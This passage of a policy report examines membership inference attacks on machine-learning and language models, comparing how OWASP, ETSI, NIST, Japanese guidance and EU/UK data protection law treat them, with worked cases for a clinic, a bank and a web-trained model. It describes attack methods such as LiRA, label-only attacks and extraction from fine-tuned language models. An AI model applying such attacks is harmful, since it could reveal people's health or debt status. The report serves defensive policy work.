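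| Using less sensitive data | Any leak of what the developer left out | Accuracy, especially for small groups | Only with access to the developer's data |
| Rate limits and access control | Attacks that need many queries, and attackers without an account | Inconvenience for customers | Rate limits, yes; internal access, no |
| DP-SGD tuned for accuracy | Most known attacks, even on outliers, until the developer pushes accuracy too far | 3 to 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | An attack can reveal a leak but can't rule one out |
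| DP-SGD with a small epsilon | Every attack, up to the proven limit | Much more accuracy, and a lot of computing | An audit can disprove the claimed epsilon; confirming it takes the code and training settings |

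## What do security baselines and data protection law require today?

Most security baselines are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them. They differ mainly in whether they call for considering membership inference, defending against it or testing for it. Data protection law in the EU and the UK is binding, but it specifies the result developers must achieve and leaves the choice of defences largely to them.

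### OWASP's draft requirements

The most specific demands appeared in a draft of OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a list of statements for an auditor to check, each beginning "Verify that". The working draft of March 2026 had a chapter on attacks, OWASP's *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, with three requirements on membership inference:

| Number | Requirement | Level | Who is responsible |
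|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3.1 | Calibrate the model's outputs, for instance by temperature scaling or added noise, to reduce overconfident predictions | 2 | Developer |
| 11.3.2 | Train on sensitive datasets with a differentially private method such as DP-SGD, and document epsilon | 2 | Developer |
| 11.3.3 | Simulate attacks, and show that their accuracy does not meaningfully exceed random guessing | 3 | Auditor |

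OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, such as those that process personal data. A clinic working to Level 2 of the draft would therefore have had to accept the accuracy loss of differentially private training whenever its data was sensitive. But only Level 3 required testing the model with attacks, so the clinic could have adopted both defences without learning how well they worked.

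OWASP introduced the section by calling differential privacy and output calibration "the most effective known defenses". That is right about differential privacy, but the evidence on calibration suggests otherwise. Temperature scaling, the first example in 11.3.1, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing its top answer.

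When a model chooses between two answers, a temperature of 2 halves the score that LiRA uses. In the earlier invented example, this lowers the target model's confidence from 0.99 to about 0.91 and its score from 4.6 to 2.3. If the attacker scales the reference models the same way, their average scores fall from 4 to 2 for models trained on the record and from 2 to 1 for the others, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5. The target's score remains 0.6 standard deviations above the first average and 2.6 above the second, so it is still about 24 times likelier to come from a model trained on the record.

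With more than two answers, an attacker who sees every probability and knows the temperature can reverse the scaling. Added noise destroys some information, but label-only attacks don't need the probabilities. Calibration is still useful to customers who rely on the model's confidence, but it is not a defence against a competent attacker.

Requirement 11.3.2 called for a documented epsilon but didn't set a maximum or specify delta or the unit of privacy. A hospital could have met it with an epsilon of 2 per patient, or with an epsilon of 8 per scan and ten scans per patient, which gives a formal epsilon of 80 per patient. Even the DP-SGD models that Aerni and colleagues tuned for accuracy, with epsilons above 3,000, would have passed. Those models resisted attacks well, so the requirement might have done some good in practice, but customers couldn't have assumed that a documented epsilon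 meant a strong guarantee.

Requirement 11.3.3 depended on accuracy, which had misled early researchers. The outliers-only attack in Carlini and colleagues' comparison was right 53.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, which an auditor might reasonably call close to guessing. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 22 times as many members as guessing would have. OWASP gave shadow-model, likelihood-ratio and label-only attacks as examples but didn't say which an auditor had to run.

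Elsewhere in the same chapter, Level 3 tests of whether altered inputs can fool a model had to include attacks designed to defeat the defences in place. The membership inference section had no such condition, although MemGuard and SELENA both looked much better before researchers attacked them that way. The word "meaningfully" also fits poorly with the draft's own principles, because two auditors could easily disagree about what it allows. According to OWASP's *Preface*, an auditor should be able to check every requirement objectively, and subjective guidance doesn't belong in the standard.

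### Related controls in the draft

Other requirements in the draft were also relevant to membership inference. At Level 1, which covers every AI system, OWASP asked developers to limit each user's query rate to make model inversion and model copying harder. This limit would also slow down anyone screening thousands of people for membership. At Level 2, to counter model inversion, OWASP asked developers of models that handle sensitive data to train with privacy-preserving techniques, such as differential privacy and gradient clipping. This requirement was looser than 11.3.2 because clipping alone would have satisfied it.

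The draft also had a separate privacy chapter. OWASP's *Appendix D*, an inventory of every control in the draft, shows what it covered:

- removing names and other identifying details from the data;
- tracking the epsilon budget, with alerts;
- formal proofs of differential privacy that also cover changes after training;
- deleting a person's data from model checkpoints and backups as well as from the original dataset;
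- using reference models to check machine unlearning.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. An auditor compares the resulting model with models that never trained on the record. If a membership test still flags the record, the unlearning probably failed. A baseline could require membership inference tests for these audits even if its drafters thought outside attackers were unlikely to use them.

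The epsilon tracking would have filled a gap in 11.3.2, which didn't require developers to add up the epsilons of several models trained on the same people's data. OWASP listed a similar oversight among the common pitfalls in the inventory.

### What happened in version 1.0

Version 1.0 has 12 chapters, down from 14 in the draft, and 191 requirements in all. It no longer has the draft's chapters on privacy and on explanations and transparency. The chapter on attacks remains, under the shorter title "Adversarial Robustness". OWASP had already planned a separate privacy chapter in an earlier outline.

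The new structure doesn't show whether OWASP dropped, moved or rewrote the three membership inference requirements. Comparing requirement numbers doesn't settle this either, because OWASP renumbered requirements between the draft and the release. In the draft, 9.4.3 covered tamper-evident audit logs and 9.4.4 covered the rotation of AI agents' credentials. In version 1.0, 9.4.3 covers credential rotation. So even if 11.3.2 covers something else in the release, the requirement on differentially private training may still be there under another number.

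In its introduction to version 1.0, OWASP does not explain the change of structure. The drafters may have merged privacy into other chapters, deferred it, or judged it outside the standard's scope, and the chapter list fits all three explanations. The introduction excludes governance and risk management, but that exclusion would not cover a requirement to train with DP-SGD.

OWASP labels the AISVS draft "Version 1.0 (Working Draft)" in its *Frontispiece* and welcomes readers to version 1.0 in its preface, so someone who quotes requirement 11.3.2 as part of "AISVS 1.0" may be quoting the draft. OWASP advises writers to put the version before a requirement's number, and says that a number without one refers to the latest text. If a hospital wrote only "11.3.2" into a contract, its supplier's obligation could change with the next release.

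OWASP's versioning rules also affect how soon a control could return. OWASP never changes a released version, so any addition has to wait for a later one. A minor version can add, remove or substantially edit requirements within the existing structure. The next minor version, 1.01, is in progress, so OWASP could add a single membership inference test to an existing section fairly soon. New chapters and sections need a major version, so a privacy chapter would have to wait for version 2.0.

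OWASP can also mark a control as immature without removing it. Its research wiki has an entry for every requirement in version 1.0, with notes on the maturity of the available tools and on open research questions. Developers can learn from these notes that a requirement is hard to meet, which they wouldn't know if the requirement were left out.

### Japan's priorities

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications chose which attacks to cover in its AI security guideline based on which were more likely. The March 2026 guideline, which followed a December 2025 report, focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and denial of service, which overloads a system so that other people can't use it. The ministry also allowed for later additions.

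The ranking is consistent with the incident record, which has no public case of membership inference outside research. But a ranking for AI systems in general may not suit a particular one. A public chatbot faces prompt injection attempts every day, while a model trained on an addiction clinic's patient records may have few users and a very sensitive list of people in its training data.

This document comes closest of these to deferral, because the ministry explained its priorities and left room to extend them. But a general provision for additions is weaker than a commitment to add a specific control by a set date.

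### ETSI's threat modelling

ETSI, a European standards body, names membership inference in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. ETSI based the standard on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025.

ETSI's principle on threats and risks requires developers and the organisations that operate AI systems to analyse threats and manage the security risks. Their threat modelling, which lists who might attack a system and how, should address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

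ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" for recommendations. Analysing threats is a requirement, but covering these particular attacks is only a recommendation, though an organisation that ignored one of the three named examples could expect to be asked why.

ETSI doesn't prescribe differential privacy, a maximum epsilon or a limit on an attack's success. A developer could consider membership inference, conclude that a model trained on public photographs reveals nothing sensitive, and record that decision. A developer at an HIV clinic should reach a very different conclusion. This flexibility makes sense because the harm varies between datasets, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement.

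Two other provisions come closer to a defence. Developers should evaluate whether a model's outputs let users reverse engineer private aspects of the model or its training data. Anyone who offers a model to outside customers through an API must also apply controls, such as rate limits, against attacks through that API. Both provisions would help a little against membership inference, but neither deals with an attacker who has the model's weights.

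### NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Exchange

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a taxonomy, so an organisation cannot pass or fail it, although it is sometimes cited as a set of requirements. It defines the attacks, sorts them by the attacker's goals and capabilities, and reviews possible defences. Membership inference has its own entry among the privacy attacks.

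Vassilev and colleagues present differential privacy as the main rigorous defence, and discuss the difficulty of choosing epsilon and the use of audits to measure what a given setting achieves. They also point out that differential privacy protects training records, so it offers no guarantee against someone copying the model, and that it isn't designed to hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a certain condition. The drafters of a baseline could cite the taxonomy for its definitions, but they would still have to write the requirement.

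The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Companies can use it to assess themselves or their suppliers. The matrix sorts threats into broad categories, including data poisoning, model theft and sensitive data disclosure. Membership inference has no category of its own and fits most naturally under sensitive data disclosure. An assessor who doesn't know the attack could overlook it and consider only leaks such as a chatbot reciting customer records.

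OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate project from AISVS, is a free guide to AI threats and controls. Its contributors helped shape ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. The 2025 edition covers model inversion and membership inference in one section.

The guide's two characteristic suggestions for these attacks are to obscure the model's confidence and to keep the model small, so it has less capacity to store individual records. Obscuring confidence has the same weakness as calibration. Hayes and colleagues' tests on language models of different sizes give some support for using a smaller model, but a developer may need a large one for the task.

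The AI Act will bind providers of high-risk systems once its rules for those systems apply. Its cybersecurity article calls for measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including "confidentiality attacks". That phrase is broad enough to include membership inference, though the article doesn't name it.

| Document | Force | Is membership inference named? | Assessment or mitigation |
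|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS draft, March 2026 (OWASP) | Voluntary, and only a draft | Yes, in its own section | Mitigation at Level 2, attack simulation at Level 3 |
| AISVS 1.0 (OWASP) | Voluntary | Not in any chapter title | A chapter on adversarial robustness, none on privacy |
| Japanese ministry's guideline | Advisory | Not one of its two priorities | Concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service |
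| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Yes, as an example for threat modelling | Assessment |
| NIST's taxonomy | Reference work | Yes, with its own entry | Describes both and requires neither |
| Cloud Security Alliance's matrix | Voluntary | Not as a threat category | Broad controls on sensitive data |
| AI Exchange (OWASP) | Advisory | Yes | Suggests mitigations |

### When does EU law treat a model as anonymous?

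The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. A developer who trains a model on personal data has to comply with the GDPR during training. The GDPR also covers the finished model unless the model is anonymous, in which case the developer can share or sell it without treating it as a collection of personal data.

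The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. The Board concluded that a model is not anonymous merely because it consists of numbers rather than records. Information about people can remain in the weights in mathematical form, and someone may be able to extract it.

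Under the Board's test, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on what other information an attacker could get, how much time and money the attack would take, and what technology is available.

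The testing a model needs also depends on who can access it. An internal model that a few employees can query doesn't need the same testing as one that anybody can download. The developer has to consider people who might get hold of the model without permission as well as its intended users.

In discussing evidence, the Board lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer's tests could cover, along with attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the recitation of training data. It cautions that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Researchers' experience with MemGuard and data-free distillation supports that caution.

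The Board didn't set a maximum true-positive rate, an epsilon or a number of reference models. But the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average isn't enough. In Aerni and colleagues' results, the most exposed pictures were at much higher risk than the average picture.

It is less clear what a successful membership test proves in law. The fact that a named person was in a clinic's training data is plainly information about that person, and it may count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The case is much weaker for a model trained on a web crawl. Jebreel and colleagues' argument about plausible deniability is also relevant to the Board's test, because an attacker who can't rule out lookalike records may not have identified anyone.

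The developer has to be able to show the authority how it reached its conclusion. The Board would expect records of the steps taken to limit personal data during training, who tested the model and how, and what the tests found. The records could also compare the amount of training data with the number of parameters. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that never ran a membership test may therefore fail in this duty even if nobody could attack its model successfully.

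Whether a model is anonymous also affects the companies that deploy it. In the Board's view, if a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data and then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation's lawfulness. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it may have to check how the developer trained it. Buyers therefore have a commercial reason to ask for attack results, whatever their chosen baseline requires.

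The opinion isn't legislation, and courts can disagree with it. But an authority that doesn't follow it risks a dispute procedure in which the Board can issue a binding decision.

### What the law requires when a baseline omits a control

A model that isn't anonymous comes under the GDPR's ordinary security rules. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation and the nature of the data. Where appropriate, it also requires regular tests of whether the measures work. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and the regulation lists large-scale processing of health data as an example.

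None of these duties depends on whether OWASP or ETSI has published a matching control. A hospital can't leave membership inference out of its impact assessment just because its baseline doesn't mention the attack. It could cite the baseline as evidence of what the industry considers normal, and an authority might give that some weight. But researchers have published attacks on machine-learning models since 2016, so the hospital could hardly argue that the risk was unknown.

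Article 32's reference to cost also helps developers, because it means they don't have to use the strongest available defence in every case. A hospital could reasonably argue that DP-SGD made its rare-disease model too inaccurate to use, particularly if it had taken less costly precautions, tested the model with its own attacks and restricted access to it. The argument would be much harder to make if anyone could download the model's weights.

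A successful attack could also be a personal data breach, since the GDPR's definition includes unauthorised disclosure caused by a failure of security. The organisation would then generally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. In practice, this duty would rarely apply to membership inference, because the attack looks like ordinary queries to the operator.

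### The UK guidance

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with very similar security duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, discusses membership inference by name in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, last substantially updated in 2023. Its example is a model that predicts when patients will leave hospital. An attacker who already has some data about a person could use the model to work out whether that person was in the training data. If so, the attacker would learn that the person had visited one of the hospitals during the period the data covers, without seeing the hospital's records.

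The ICO notes that membership inference doesn't necessarily reveal anything about a person beyond their presence in the training data. But it treats the attack as a security risk that developers should assess, even without evidence that criminals use it. It says organisations that train models and give them to others should assess whether the models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack, and take appropriate steps to reduce the risk.

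The ICO advises developers to avoid overfitting and to consider whether users need to see confidence scores, but it doesn't prescribe one defence. An organisation that offers a model through an API could also monitor queries for suspicious patterns and limit their rate. These less expensive measures protect average records better than outliers.

The ICO points out that support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers store some of their training examples as part of the model. Anyone with the file may be able to read those records directly, without an inference attack. If the examples are about identifiable people, a developer who shares the model is sharing personal data, even if the model scores low on a membership test.

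The ICO put its AI guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so some details may change. It had already told developers to keep up with new methods of attack and defence. A hospital that tested a model only with the 2017 loss-threshold attack would ignore LiRA, RMIA and much of what researchers have learned since about which patients are most exposed.

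## Should a baseline defer the control or require it now?

A control against membership inference could require considering the attack, testing for it, or training with a particular defence such as DP-SGD. People who disagree about deferring "the control" may have different requirements in mind. There is a strong case for deferring a general requirement to use differential privacy, but a weak one for deferring a requirement to consider the attack or, for a small model, to test for it.

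### The case for waiting

The most obvious reason to defer the control is the lack of known victims. MITRE ATLAS gives membership inference its lowest rating, Feasible. It gives its highest, Realized, to copying a model, poisoning its training data and hiding malware in a model file. A drafter with room for one more requirement can cite real incidents to justify addressing one of those three attacks instead.

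But drafters don't always wait for incidents. *AI セキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025), an expert panel's report for Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, treats denial of service as one of its two priorities because an attacker needs only a prompt, although MITRE rates that attack only Demonstrated. It also recommends weighing the size of the harm alongside its likelihood for each system. Membership inference is harder to carry out, but its harm ranges from none to the disclosure of an HIV diagnosis, so a single ranking can't be right for every system.

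Lost accuracy is a better reason to wait. Suppose a screening model examines 20,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have a rare disease, and differentially private training (DP-SGD) lowers the share it detects from 90% to 85%. Ten more patients a year would then go undiagnosed. A drafter who requires DP-SGD has to believe that the disclosures it prevents matter more than those ten cases, but has no record of disclosures to cite. The requirement would also reduce accuracy most at small hospitals, which have the least data.

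This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary precautions against overfitting, which often don't reduce accuracy. Private training is improving, so its current drawbacks are a reason to reconsider it in a few years. That only works if the drafters record that the question is still open.

Auditors can rarely confirm that low-effort defences work. Even a documented epsilon can be too large to give a useful privacy guarantee, and a customer who sees the control marked as met may ask fewer questions than one who sees no such control. OWASP's own rule against subjective guidance is a principled reason to leave a vague control out until someone words it better.

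But OWASP didn't apply that principle very strictly elsewhere. At Level 2, its draft asked developers to document their alignment training so that others could reproduce it. An auditor can check that documentation without learning whether the model behaves well. Documentation also has some value, because an informed customer who reads "epsilon 3,000" can choose another supplier. Drafters can fix much of the problem by specifying the attack, the planted records and the false-positive rate.

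Checking each control also leaves less time for the others. Version 1.0 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements, so an auditor with ten working days must check about 19 a day. For a public chatbot, an hour spent on membership inference probably means an hour less for prompt injection, which attackers try constantly.

This is less of a problem because the defences overlap. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists monitoring, rate limits and access control under prompt injection, model copying and membership inference. An organisation that adopts them against attacks already in use also gets some protection against membership inference, although a rate limit won't stop an attack that needs one query per record. The remaining mitigations apply to the training data and the training process, and a baseline can require them only of developers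 whose data warrants them.

### The case for acting now

A membership attack leaves little trace, so attacks may have happened even if none are on record. If each attack had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 attacks had become public. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the same would be true of 3,000 attacks. The lack of recorded incidents is therefore good evidence that attacks are not widespread, but it does little to rule out a few hundred.

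The same arithmetic could be used to justify believing in any undetectable attack, so the argument needs independent evidence that the attack works. That evidence exists for models fine-tuned on private text and for overfitted classifiers, but not for single pages in a web crawl.

*Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, calls the risk greatly underestimated, while noting that it depends on the model's size and its tendency to overfit. The paper imagines a stranger with only API access to a chatbot who works out whether a particular patient, employee or customer was in its training data. The quiz attack on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o comes close to this scenario, though it raises too many false alarms to identify one person with confidence.

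Deferring a control does the most damage when the effects of the delay can't be undone. An operator can quickly add a rate limit to a running service, but differential privacy has to be part of training, so a baseline that requires it from 2029 does nothing for a model trained without it in 2026. If the developer has published the weights, copies will stay in circulation whatever the baseline later requires, and machine unlearning could change only the developer's own copy.

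A published model also becomes easier to attack over time, because its weights stay the same while attacks improve. A developer who tested a model with the loss-threshold attack in 2017 and then released its weights could not have recalled them when the stronger LiRA attack appeared in 2021.

This argument is much weaker for hosted models, because an operator who keeps the model in-house can retrain and replace it. An attacker might copy a hosted model by querying it, but according to the OWASP AI Exchange, such copies are usually too rough for anything except evasion attacks, which alter an input to get a wrong answer. A stolen weights file gives an exact copy, so the guide also recommends protecting the file. The harm can shrink as the data ages. A ten-year-old list of a store's customers is worth very little, but a ten-year-old HIV diagnosis is as private as ever.

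Because attacks keep improving, it is also risky to write a particular test into a baseline. A requirement that names only LiRA may be as outdated in five years as one that named only the loss threshold would be now. Drafters could keep the list of attacks in a separate document and update it more often than the baseline.

Buyers may also rely on a baseline more heavily than its drafters intend. OWASP suggests citing specific AISVS requirements when choosing suppliers. If a clinic's contract asks for "AISVS Level 2" and that level has no control for membership inference, the supplier has little commercial reason to test for it, and the clinic's manager may never learn that such a test exists. Data protection law still applies, as a hospital with a legal department will probably know, but a clinic with four doctors may well assume the standard lists all its duties.

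Even sceptics accept that membership in some training sets is itself confidential. Jebreel and colleagues describe these as datasets whose members all share one confidential value, and that shared value weakens their argument from plausible deniability. If two records in an addiction clinic's data match what Alice knows about her neighbour Neil, he can still claim that neither is his, but he can't point to a difference in diagnosis because both indicate addiction. This supports requiring the control for such training sets only.

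### A control for sensitive data only

The simplest compromise is to require the control only when the training data is sensitive. An older version of the OWASP AI Exchange told readers to ignore threats to the confidentiality of training data if their data wasn't sensitive. OWASP's AISVS draft likewise asked for differentially private training only on sensitive datasets.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as sensitive. A developer should ask whether a stranger would learn something private about a person by finding their name on a list of everyone in the training data. For a supermarket's loyalty scheme the answer is usually no. For an addiction clinic it is yes, although a developer who looked only at the ages and dates in the clinic's appointment table could conclude that it contains nothing private. The developer should have to write down the answer and the reasons for it, because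 answering "no" saves a lot of work and so there is an incentive to do it.

### A duty to assess or test

A baseline can require developers to assess a model's exposure without prescribing a mitigation. Assessing the risk on paper, as ETSI recommends, needs no computing. Testing a small image classifier by training 64 reference models at six minutes each takes under seven hours. Hardly any developers have the resources to run the same test on a large language model, so a general duty would have to allow checks that need less computing, such as comparing losses on training and test data and trying to extract known training text.

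A developer could run the test, find a serious leak, file the result and release the model anyway. But a data protection authority can ask for the file, and a developer who knew about a leak is in a worse position than one who never tested for it. That might tempt some developers to run the weakest test that qualifies, which is another reason for the baseline to name the attacks the test must include. The duty to test would have more effect if developers also had to show the result to buyers.

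### A non-binding annex

The Japanese panel put membership inference in an annex on image classifiers. Its main text covers language models, but attacks on image classifiers can sometimes carry over to language models that also accept images. The annex recommends countering membership inference by rounding the confidence scores and avoiding overfitting.

Drafters can use an annex to tell developers that the threat exists and to try out wording before anybody's certificate depends on it. But nobody audits an annex, so weak advice can survive in it for a long time. For example, rounding the scores does nothing against label-only attacks, and an auditor who had to attack the model would notice that quickly.

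### A requirement with a future date

The payment card industry has used requirements that take effect on a set date on a large scale. The PCI Security Standards Council publishes PCI DSS, a security standard for organisations that handle card data. The council released version 4.0 in early 2022, retired the previous version on 31 March 2024, and made a further group of requirements binding on 31 March 2025 (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, 2023).

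The future-dated requirements made up 51 of the 64 new ones, according to an interview in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now Is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements*. BDO's *PCI DSS Version 4.0 Implementation Timeline* explains that they were best practice until the final date, so organisations could leave them for later, and that assessors had to consider them after that date. The Cloud Security Alliance says the delay was meant to allow extra time for the most significant changes. A company that read the standard in 2023 could already see what it would have to do in 2025 and how an assessor would test it.

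A requirement that takes effect on a set date would work well for membership tests, because developers mainly need time to learn the methods and build the tools. It would work less well for differential privacy, because a hospital that has to reach a small epsilon without losing accuracy on rare diseases needs research that may not be ready by that date. If it isn't, the drafters would have to enforce a rule that harms patients or postpone it, and suppliers would take the next date less seriously after a postponement.

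Drafters would also have to specify whether the requirement covers only models trained after it takes effect or all models in use after that date. This question doesn't arise for most payment controls. A shop, for example, can change how its staff log in by a given day and be safer from then on, but a model trained before that day keeps whatever it has memorised. Covering all models in use would force some developers to retrain.

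OWASP could use this approach without breaking its rule against editing released versions, because a requirement written to apply "from January 2029" doesn't need editing when that date arrives.

### Stating the reason for a gap

The Japanese panel's report has a good example of an explained gap, though on a different subject. The panel left out AI agents, which pursue goals by themselves and can operate other software, because the technology was changing too fast for anyone to settle the threats and defences. It expected the ministry to add to the guideline later, after another panel review if necessary, but didn't set a date.

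The baseline from RAND, a US research organisation, comes closer to leaving a gap without saying so. Among its design-phase controls, membership inference appears once, as one of the reasons for dividing a network into segments. Segmentation keeps intruders away from the model and its data, but it does nothing about a person with permission to query the model, who is the usual attacker in the research. A reader who finds "membership inference" in the table could easily believe that the control deals with the attack.

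An explained deferral takes only a few lines. An invented example:

> We have deferred differentially private training from this version because it reduces accuracy on rare cases. Developers should test their models for membership inference now if a person's presence in the training data would reveal a health condition, a debt or a criminal record. We will review this decision by June 2029, or earlier if private training at an epsilon of 2 per patient comes within two points of ordinary training on an agreed medical benchmark.

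Stating the reason lets later drafters check whether it still holds, and the second sentence is there so that the people most at risk don't wait. The trigger should be something researchers can measure at any time, such as the accuracy of private training or the strength of the latest attacks. A rise in MITRE's rating would be less reliable, because it requires somebody to notice an attack that is very hard to notice. The fixed date is there in case nobody takes the measurements.

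### A language model trained on the public web

Deferring a control against membership inference is reasonable when a company trains a large language model on public web pages and releases the weights. Attacks on single pre-training texts do little better than guessing, and confirming that a crawler fetched a public page seldom harms anyone. Differentially private training would also make the model much less useful.

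The company should still have to assess the risk, because it depends on what the crawl contains, which outsiders can't see. A crawl can pick up leaked patient letters or an unprotected database. The company may also have added its users' conversations, which were never public. If a search of the data finds private records, the company can remove them. If it keeps them, the conditional control should apply.

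The reason for deferral would also fail if someone published an attack that reliably identified individual training texts at a low false-positive rate on a model of this size. A high score on the WikiMIA benchmark wouldn't count. An attack that combined evidence from everything one person had written would also matter.

A baseline should require an extraction test before release even if it defers the membership control. Recitation of training data is a separate risk, and the company can't recall the weights once they are released.

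### A classifier trained on one clinic's patients

Suppose an addiction clinic trains a classifier on the records of 2,000 patients to predict who will drop out of treatment. Everyone in the data has been treated for addiction, which makes this the clearest case for requiring a control now.

The clinic can collect the evidence itself by training 64 models, each on a random half of the patients, and attacking each one using the other 63 as reference models. Every model leaves out 1,000 patients, so the clinic gets 64,000 tests on non-members and can measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The figure will be approximate, because the same patients recur in many of the tests, and models trained on half the data probably memorise more than the final one will. The clinic should look at the most exposed patients separately.

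If the test finds a leak, the easiest remedy may be a simpler model. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests linear models, which add up weighted inputs, because they are less likely than neural networks to overfit individual records. With 20 facts about each patient, a linear model learns only 21 numbers, so it can memorise little about 2,000 people, though an extreme outlier can still shift it. If the simpler model is too inaccurate, the clinic can try patient-level differential privacy and count how many more drop-outs the model misses.

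A baseline could accept either remedy, requiring the clinic to pass a specified test or to restrict the model to staff who already have access to the patients' records. If the clinic wants to publish the weights, it should have to pass the test and report results for the most exposed patients as well as the average.

At a general hospital, membership would reveal much less, and the same test result might justify lighter controls. The decision therefore depends on what membership reveals, how exposed the most vulnerable patients are, and who can access the model.

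### A model fine-tuned on a bank's customer records

In the last case, a bank fine-tunes a language model on customer records, and its staff query the model through an internal interface. Fine-tuned models leak far more than pre-trained ones, but many of the staff can already look up whether somebody is a customer. Membership reveals more if the bank trained only on a sensitive group, such as customers in debt collection. Suppose these are 5% of all customers, and an employee can obtain the token losses that the window-based attack WBC needs. If the attack flagged a colleague's record, then at its average success rates the chance that the colleague is in debt collection would rise from 5% to about 43%.

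Recitation is probably the greater danger. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that once data is in a generative model, nobody can enforce the original differences in access rights. A branch clerk who isn't allowed to open the private-banking files could ask the model about them. The bank can avoid this by leaving the records out of training and letting the system look them up when someone asks a question. The Japanese panel advises basing access to such look-up data on each user's role.

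If the bank does train on the records, a testing requirement suits it well. The draft AISVS required simulated membership attacks at Level 3, which OWASP intends for regulated industries, among others. The bank should run its tests through the interface the staff use and include attempts to extract records. The decisive evidence is whether those tests recover anything the person asking isn't already entitled to see.

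Deferring a heavier control, such as private fine-tuning, carries relatively little risk for the bank, because it can withdraw the model at any time and knows who sent each query. If it reviews its logs, an absence of incidents is better evidence than it would be for a public service. It makes sense to review the decision when there is a change in who has access. If the bank turns the model into a customer chatbot, it exposes the model to the kind of stranger JetBrains describes, and it should repeat the tests before the chatbot opens.
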